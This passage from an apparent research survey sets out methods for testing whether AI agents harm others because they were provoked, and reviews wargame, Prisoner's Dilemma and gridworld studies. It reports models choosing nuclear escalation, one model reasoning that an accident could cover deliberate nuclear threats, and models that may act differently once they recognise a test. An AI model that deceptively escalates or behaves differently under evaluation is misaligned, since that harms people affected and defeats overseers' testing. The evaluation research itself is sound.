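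Unlike spinning, a hit also interrupts the agent and moves it. The earlier control tests that part of the disturbance by having the game take the agent out of play without a shot.

The closest equivalent of a price rise is an unusual act that benefits the focal agent, such as the co-player walking away from an apple it was about to take. If the agent then fires more often, its response doesn't depend on whether the act helps or harms it. If it fires less often, it may be responding to the kindness, or it may have less reason to compete because it has more apples. Another set of replays, in which an apple appears by chance, would separate these explanations.

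An agent that attacks after kind acts might be following a rule against any change of routine, like the firms in the hypothetical example, or it might be confused. The replays alone may not be enough to tell which. The difference matters little to an operator, since either way the agent is dangerous to a co-player that behaves unexpectedly.

With a third player present, the co-player can hit the bystander while the focal agent watches. If the focal agent then fires at the co-player as often as it does after being hit itself, its response does not depend on being the victim. The agent may be defending itself against a player that has shown it is dangerous, or it may be punishing an attack on someone else. Disarming the co-player after its shot would help to distinguish these explanations. If the agent fires no more often than usual, its response is specific to hits on itself.

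The same attack can also take place outside the focal agent's view, in a part of the map that doesn't affect it. The agent should then do harm at its usual rate. If the rate rises, either the attack is affecting the agent indirectly, such as by changing the co-player's later moves, or the replay software has a fault.

The focal agent should also face co-players from other training runs, with its learning switched off so that it can't adapt during the test. If a hit from these co-players also raises its harm rate by about 30 points, the response isn't specific to the original co-player. If the effect disappears, the result applies only to the original pair.

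The effect of a hit can disappear because the agent attacks strangers anyway, which would not be reassuring. For example, the agent might fire at a stranger in 70 of 100 replays after a hit and in 68 of 100 without one. Something similar happened when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a price cut between strangers. Prices were already so low and irregular that the cut had no visible effect. The researcher should therefore report both harm rates as well as the difference. The researcher should also take care with starting positions, because strangers may gather in different places and give the focal agent fewer chances to fire.

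Before testing the trained agent, the researcher can write a simple program that gathers apples and fires only at a player that has hit it. This program is a positive control, because the researcher already knows that its attacks are provoked. If the replays show no effect for this program, the test is faulty. For example, the window may be too short, or the edit may not change what the program observes. A second program that retaliates after only one hit in ten would show whether the test can also detect a weak response.

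A scripted program does not show that the trained agent's network could have learned to retaliate. To test that, the researcher has to train a network of the same design to copy the script, much as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put their punishment rules into tables of the same size. If the copy retaliates and the trained agent doesn't, the network's design isn't the reason the trained agent doesn't retaliate.

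An agent known to ignore hits is just as useful. It could be a script that fires at random, or a network trained with a penalty like the one Sivachandran and Paleja used. If the test found an effect in this agent, it would be a false alarm or a sign that the hit changes the agent's opportunities. Untrained networks are a further check, since the random pricing tables produced some of what looks like a learned response without any learning.

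The harmless surprise and the two agents with known answers are worth including in every study, because even a large effect is hard to interpret without them. The bystander matters if the agent being tested will work in groups. The unfamiliar co-player matters if the tested agent will meet agents it did not train with, as most released agents will.

### Where price cuts and attacks differ

A researcher can match a price cut with a price rise of exactly the same size, but an attack has no opposite that can be matched this way. The gift of an apple may be much less noticeable to the agent than being shot, so a weak response to the gift is less informative than a weak response to a price rise would be.

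Matching a rival's price cut is also normal competition and benefits customers, whereas firing at another player is harmful whatever the reason. When two firms stop undercutting each other, customers pay more, but two players that stop shooting usually harm nobody. A regulator might want to use pairings with strangers to break up the firms' arrangement, while the game's operator would try to avoid such pairings to keep the peace between players.

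The pricing programs are far simpler than most agents that can attack. They remember one period and see everything relevant, so a researcher can follow all 225 starting points and calculate the best plan against each program exactly. A gridworld agent with a recurrent network has too many states for this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that their argument about repeating prices does not carry over to programs based on neural networks, although the forced rise and the stranger pairings do. An agent with a longer memory could also stay hostile to one player for many steps, which a program that sees only the last two prices cannot do unless those prices still reflect the cut.

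A price cut also doesn't remove a rival from play or move it, so the pricing studies didn't need to control for changed opportunity. Their finding that most programs respond to a price rise as they do to a cut is therefore no reason to expect the same of agents that fight. Those programs had hardly any experience of either event by the end of training, whereas an agent trained in a game full of shooting will have been attacked many times. Before running the replays, the researcher can count how often the focal agent was hit in training, and be especially careful with the placebo edits if the number is small.

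## What forced provocations have shown in games and language-model agents

Researchers outside economics have also forced provocations such as betrayals, thefts and invasions on agents, mostly to study cooperation. Harm in these studies usually means lowering another player's payoff rather than shooting them. The table lists four ways to create the provocation, ordered from least to most like a full replay.

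| Design | How the attack arises | Where the focal agent's past comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Invented history | The researcher describes it in the prompt | The researcher writes it |
| Scripted opponent | The opponent follows a fixed rule that makes it attack | The agent plays against the script |
| Forced move | The researcher overrides a move in a running game | The agent plays against its usual co-player |
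| Edited replay | The researcher restores a saved state and overrides a move | The agent's own episode, which the researcher also continues without the edit |

The Werewolf replays described earlier are edited replays, but not of attacks.

### Betrayals that happen only in the prompt

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told language models how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ended and asked for their next move. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

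The prompt described a round that had never taken place, in which, for example, the agent had cooperated and received 10 penalty points while its opponent had defected and received none. Two agents run by the same model then decided whether to apologise, saw each other's decisions, and chose their next moves. The table shows how often the second agent cooperated after the first had apologised.

| Model | After the first agent alone had defected | After both had defected |
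|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 50% |

All four models cooperated less after a one-sided betrayal than after mutual defection. The researchers assigned the outcomes, so a hidden common cause, such as scarcity, can't explain the gap. But the second agent's own supposed move also differs between the two conditions. Comparing a betrayal with mutual cooperation would be cleaner, because the second agent cooperates in both and only the other player's move differs.

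These agents were also responding to an apology that followed the betrayal, and the first agent chose whether to apologise. With Claude, the betrayed agent cooperated in 76% of trials with an apology and 46% of those without one, but as Ufeoshi and colleagues point out, such comparisons show only an association.

An invented history also leaves out most of the past, and a small addition can change the result. When Mistral's prompt included only a betrayal by its opponent, both agents defected in all 30 trials. When the prompt also included one earlier round, both agents cooperated in 103 of 480 trials. Nearly all of these were among the 120 trials in which both agents had cooperated in the earlier round, so the rate of mutual cooperation in that group was up to 86%. A researcher who used only the shorter prompt would have concluded that Mistral never returns to cooperation after a betrayal.

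The invented past may also be one that the agent would never have produced. Suppose an agent cooperates at the start of only 20 games in 100, and each time first writes a plan to forgive one betrayal. If the opponent then defects, the agent retaliates 20% of the time. The same model might retaliate in 60% of trials if the prompt shows that it cooperated but contains no such plan. The 60% rate describes how the model responds to that prompt, but it poorly predicts what the agent would do in its own games.

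### An invasion in which most agents are bystanders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used an invented event to open a longer game. Eight agents, all run by the same model, each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. One opening was neutral, one described an invasion, and one described a cyberattack. The researchers ran each opening ten times with each model.

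Each action received a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. The table gives the average score per country and the share of violent, non-nuclear actions for four models that are now old.

| Model | Score, neutral | Score, invasion | Score, cyberattack | Violent, neutral | Violent, invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 | 2.00% | 0.55% |
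| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 2.58% | 4.81% |

The invasion raised all four models' scores by 1 to 2 points, but the margins of error on these differences are at least as large. GPT-3.5's share of violent actions fell. A fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions after every opening, so its most extreme violence did not depend on an earlier attack.

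The average score could change little even if these models respond strongly when invaded. In the invasion opening, a country called Orange attacks one called Purple, and the average covers both countries and six bystanders. If Purple's score rose by 8 points and no other country's changed, the average would rise by only 1.

The score also counts public criticism and trade restrictions as non-violent escalation, so it rises when a bystander condemns the invasion. It also rises if Orange continues its attack. A better measure would be how often Purple acts violently against Orange in each opening. Someone could calculate this without rerunning the game, because Rivera and colleagues released their data and every action has a named target.

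The neutral opening is also an imperfect control because it contains no event, while the invasion text describes bombed cities, at least 500 deaths and a nuclear warning. A third opening with an equally alarming disaster, such as an earthquake in Purple, would help show whether the models respond to the attack or to any bad news.

### Opponents that always attack

An agent facing a scripted opponent at least plays the game itself. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained neural networks to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Selfish networks learned to always defect. Baker therefore had networks share their rewards during training, in proportions that changed from game to game, and gave each network only an unreliable hint about the proportions. Each network then had to work out from the other's behaviour whether the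 other was a friend.

For the test, Baker removed the reward sharing and had each network play ten rounds against an opponent that always defected and ten against one that always cooperated. Baker measured reciprocity as how many more times the network defected against the defector than against the cooperator. Networks trained with shared rewards and unreliable hints defected more against the defector. Selfish networks would score about zero because they defect against everyone.

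Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points, and mutual defection gave each 0. A lone defector received 4 points, and its victim lost 2. Defecting therefore earned a player exactly 2 points more in that round than cooperating, whether the opponent cooperated or defected, so a larger immediate reward can't explain the extra defections.

Another test ruled out the network's own losses as the reason it defected. Three players took turns playing in pairs, but the network being tested only watched until the last round, when it played against a scripted player for the first time. It still defected much more often against a player it had seen defect than against one it had seen cooperate. It had lost nothing to that player, so it was responding to the player's conduct. The test doesn't show whether the network was punishing that conduct or protecting itself from more of it.

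Neither test isolates a single provocation, because the two opponents differ in every round and the network's own moves soon differ too. Baker's comparison shows that a network treats habitual defectors and habitual cooperators differently, but not how it would respond to one defection in the middle of a friendly game, which is what an insertion tests.

### Why a peaceful script is not a neutral control

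An agent can harm an opponent because that opponent never attacks. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 30 rounds against one of five fixed strategies, without knowing which. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the study estimated how strongly the model believed it faced a particular strategy. In one game traced in detail, the model became convinced in round 14 that its opponent always cooperated, and its probability of defecting then rose sharply.

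Suppose an agent defects in nine rounds out of ten against a constant defector and in seven out of ten against a constant cooperator. The difference is only two rounds, but the agent could still be highly provocable. It may exploit the cooperator because it has learned that the cooperator never retaliates. A better control is an opponent that cooperates but retaliates when the agent defects, because this gives the agent less reason to exploit it.

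High retaliation rates alone are equally hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts and then decided whether to honour them. When the other party broke the contract immediately, agents did the same in 89.5–100% of the relevant games, but they also frequently broke contracts with partners that cooperated. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an older Gemini model answered a defection with a defection 84.9% of the time, or 96.6% when it considered the opponent's point of view in its written reasoning. Those figures come from unaltered games, so the opponent's defections may have followed Gemini's own.

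The gridworld games in Melting Pot have a similar problem with controls. In its Territory games, players earn points by painting walls in their own colour, and two hits remove a player permanently. Agapiou and colleagues describe a scenario in which the visitor does nothing, as well as the one with an aggressive visitor mentioned earlier. Comparing the two may not reliably show how much the residents' violence depends on provocation.

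However, the idle visitor is an easy target, and others can take its share of the walls. Agapiou and colleagues expect that, in one version of the game, this empty territory could tempt neighbours to invade and set off a series of conflicts. The residents might therefore fight more when the visitor is idle than when it is aggressive, even if being attacked makes them more violent. A visitor in another version, which claims a moderate territory and mostly tolerates its neighbours, would be a better control.

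Melting Pot's main score is the average number of points the residents earn, so a researcher studying provocation would also need to record who shoots whom. A resident's shots at the aggressor may be replies, but its shots at other residents are probably part of a wider fight or displaced harm.

Language-model studies can also script a player to break promises. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if all four take part, and hunting a hare, which is safe. The software makes one player announce "stag" every round and then hunt hare. After one such betrayal, an agent run by Mixtral, an older open model, reasoned that the player would probably do it again and that hunting stag would risk earning nothing. If the agent then hunts hare, it is protecting itself, and its reasoning doesn't suggest a wish to punish.

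Results from scripted partners may not carry over to live ones, which can apologise, escalate or change strategy. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) offers a way to check this for changes in a prompt's wording. It measures how much rewording the prompt alters cooperation against four fixed strategies, then subtracts this from the change when two language models play each other. A researcher could do the same with a provocation by inserting one defection in a game with a scripted partner and another in a game with a live one.

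### Accidents in a nuclear crisis

A later wargame contains something close to a random insertion. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. In each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action at the same time. Occasionally, the software replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one. It told that model the change was an accident but showed its opponent only the action. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

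Chance decides when an accident happens, so an accident can't be a response to what the opponent was about to do. A researcher could compare turns where a model chose the same action, looking at the opponent's next move when an accident made the action more aggressive and when the software carried it out as chosen. Any average difference would be an effect of the extra aggression. This would be stronger evidence than Payne's finding that opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, because models tend to take such actions in games that are already violent, where the opponent might have escalated anyway.

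The accident comparison is imperfect because an accident also makes the announced intention look like a lie, and the opponent may be responding to the apparent deceit. The accident is also visible to the model that had it, so that model's later moves may change too. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats, since the opponent might take both for parts of one plan. The opponent's next move is therefore easier to interpret than the rest of the game.

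Payne's results also show that harm can depend heavily on conditions other than provocation. On a scale that ends at 1,000, GPT-5.2's highest level of escalation was typically 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. An accident study should therefore compare replies within the same scenario and at a similar point in the game.

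### One forced betrayal

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* forced specific moves in a game between two firms. Each firm chooses a quantity to produce, and its profit is

quantity × (15 − total quantity).

Both firms do well if each produces 3.75. By round 5, two agents run by Gemini Pro had settled on that amount. In round 6, the software made the second agent produce 5.625, which raised its own profit and cut the first agent's. The first agent responded by producing 5. In round 7, the software made the second agent produce only 2.5, and the first returned to 3.75.

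Most of the first response, which the paper calls tit-for-tat retaliation, could be ordinary self-interest. If the first agent expected its opponent to keep producing 5.625, its own most profitable quantity would be (15 − 5.625) / 2, or about 4.69. Self-interest would then explain about 0.94 of its 1.25 increase, leaving about 0.31 unexplained. That remainder would lower the agent's profit by about 0.1 and its opponent's by about 1.8, which is consistent with mild punishment. But the agent may simply have returned to 5, the quantity at which both agents started and at which neither can gain by changing alone.

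The response to the concession is harder to explain by immediate self-interest. If the opponent kept producing 2.5, the most profitable reply would be 6.25, yet the agent cut its production to 3.75. It may have been rewarding the concession, or returning to normal as it would after any single disturbance. An additional run with the betrayal but no concession would help distinguish these explanations.

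The paper also fits a formula in which the agent gives one weight to its opponent's profit and another to keeping their quantities similar. It treats the first weight as trust and infers that trust fell to zero after the betrayal. But a single quantity can't determine both weights. A quantity of 5 fits a trust of zero and a similarity weight of 1, but it fits a trust of 0.5 and a similarity weight of 5.5 equally well.

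The prompt may matter more than either weight. The paper includes a prompt for a related game, about sharing network capacity, that tells agents to punish an opponent that exploits them. If the agents in this game had a similar instruction, their retaliation would show that the model follows instructions, but not that it retaliates without being told to. Repeating an unedited run from the end of round 5 many times, with a neutral prompt, would turn this demonstration into a proper test.

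### Forced cheating in a trading game

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes the gridworld experiment closest to an edited replay. Four agents gather fruit on one side of a map and greens on the other. An agent earns 1 point for eating both in the same step, but only 0.1 for eating one kind. At night, agents lose points in the dark, so they gather around a campfire. After long training, they learned to trade there. Two agents stand a square apart, each drops some food, and they swap places to collect what the other dropped.

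Garbus and Pollack suspected that the agents kept this distance to avoid being cheated. They took over one agent at a time and made it try to cheat in two ways. In one, it dropped food, waited for its partner to do the same, then took its own food back before going for the partner's. In the other, it tried to grab the partner's food without offering any. In every pair, across four training runs, the partner saved its own food by taking it back.

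This is good evidence that the agents respond to cheating, because Garbus and Pollack changed the cheater's moves directly. However, the response was self-defence, since taking the food back prevented a loss and did not otherwise harm the cheater.

They also sent agents to steal from other pairs, and seven of the eight pairs lost at least one item. Some pairs then refused to trade any more. This hurt the two trading partners, since a trade was worth about 4.5 points while a theft took away about 0.5. It didn't hurt the thief, so it looks more like caution than retaliation. Some pairs guarded against one outsider and ignored another, so a test with only one attacker could mislead us about how an agent responds to attacks in general.

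In a fifth training run, a pink agent learned to leave some greens for an orange agent, which walked off to collect them while pink traded with a blue agent. Garbus and Pollack then steered pink to leave nothing. Orange stood in the way of the trade and took up squares the other two needed. This resembles a removal, except that the steering removed a gift instead of an attack, and harm followed.

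A simpler explanation for orange's apparent penalty for not paying may be that the greens drew orange away, and without them it stayed near the other food. A researcher could test this by having the game put the same greens on the same square without pink dropping them. If orange still leaves, it is responding to the food, whoever provided it. Garbus and Pollack also had to steer pink during the trade, because pink wouldn't trade until it had left its gift, so orange faced more than one change in pink's behaviour.

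Garbus and Pollack mostly describe what the agents did instead of comparing how often they did it with and without the forced move. Their descriptions are enough to show that the agents responded to the move, but not how much more likely the move made that response.

### Attacks the co-player would never make

A forced attack, like any inserted action, may be unlike anything the focal agent encountered in training, so the agent's response may be weak evidence of what it has learned. Baker raises this concern about agents trained only with cooperative partners. The trading agents had probably encountered cheating in training, since Garbus and Pollack expect selfish agents to learn early to pick up whatever others drop.

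Unlikely attacks can also distort an average. Suppose that in half the saved states the co-player would normally fire with a probability of 20%, and that a hit there raises the harm rate by 10 percentage points. In the other half, it would fire with a probability of only 0.1%, but a hit raises the harm rate by 50 points. If the researcher inserts one hit into every state, the average effect is 30 points. If each state counts in proportion to how likely the co-player is to fire there, it is

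(0.2 × 10 + 0.001 × 50) / (0.2 + 0.001) ≈ 10 points.

The 10-point figure applies to play with the present co-player. The 30-point figure, or even the 50-point one, may be more relevant if a faulty or hostile player could join. Both kinds of figure are worth reporting, along with how often the co-player would have made each forced move without being forced.

The forced betrayal in the production game is fairly realistic. Producing 5.625 is the most profitable reply to a firm that produces 3.75, so a selfish opponent could easily have chosen it. The player that announces "stag" every round but never hunts one is less realistic, since few partners would keep making a promise they had so openly broken.

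A language-model co-player may also try to make up for an attack that it never chose. In the apology experiments, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were told in their prompts that they had betrayed a cooperative opponent. Both almost always apologised, and then cooperated at least 96% of the time. If a researcher forces such a model to attack and then lets it act freely, it may see the attack in its history, apologise, and calm the focal agent, whereas a co-player that had attacked deliberately might have attacked again. The researcher should therefore record messages as well as actions, and add runs in which the co-player can't send messages.

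### Whether the agent recognises a test

A language model may behave differently if it realises that a situation is artificial, though the evidence from these provocation studies is indirect. In the scarcity study described earlier, GPT-4o attacked much less when the prompt presented the situation as a game. In the traced Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt named neither the game nor the opponent's strategy, but the model worked out that its opponent always cooperated and then became more likely to defect. Noticing that an opponent follows a script is different from noticing a test, but the result shows that a model may work out an experiment's design even when the prompt doesn't reveal it.

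The studies in this section also differ in what the model is told. Ufeoshi and colleagues tell it that it is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, while Rivera and colleagues tell it that its actions will have real-world consequences and do not mention a simulation. This alone could make their results differ.

A replay partly controls for the model's suspicion that it is being tested, because the edited and unedited runs share the same past. Any suspicion formed before the attack is present in both runs, but it can still change the result, as in these hypothetical harm rates.

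| What the model believes | With the attack | Without the attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| It is a test, so it restrains itself generally | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| It is a test, so it ignores provocation | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

In the second row, the researcher would measure the effect of the attack correctly but underestimate how dangerous the agent is. In the third, the attack would seem to have no effect. To find out which row applies, the researcher can repeat both kinds of replay, once with a prompt that makes the situation look more realistic and once with a prompt that calls it an exercise.

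If a friendly co-player suddenly attacks for no reason, the model may infer that someone is controlling the co-player and that it is being tested. The unedited run contains no such clue, so the difference between the runs would combine the effect of the attack with the effect of the suspicion. Another run that forces a harmless move, just as out of character, would help separate the two effects.

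The researcher can also use a saved state to question the model without disturbing the experiment, by copying the state just after the attack, asking the copy whether it thinks the co-player is acting freely, and then discarding the copy. The answer is only a rough guide, because a model may not report a suspicion that affects its behaviour, and the question may prompt a suspicion it didn't have. If many copies say that the attack looked staged, the researcher should choose a more plausible moment for it and run the replays again.
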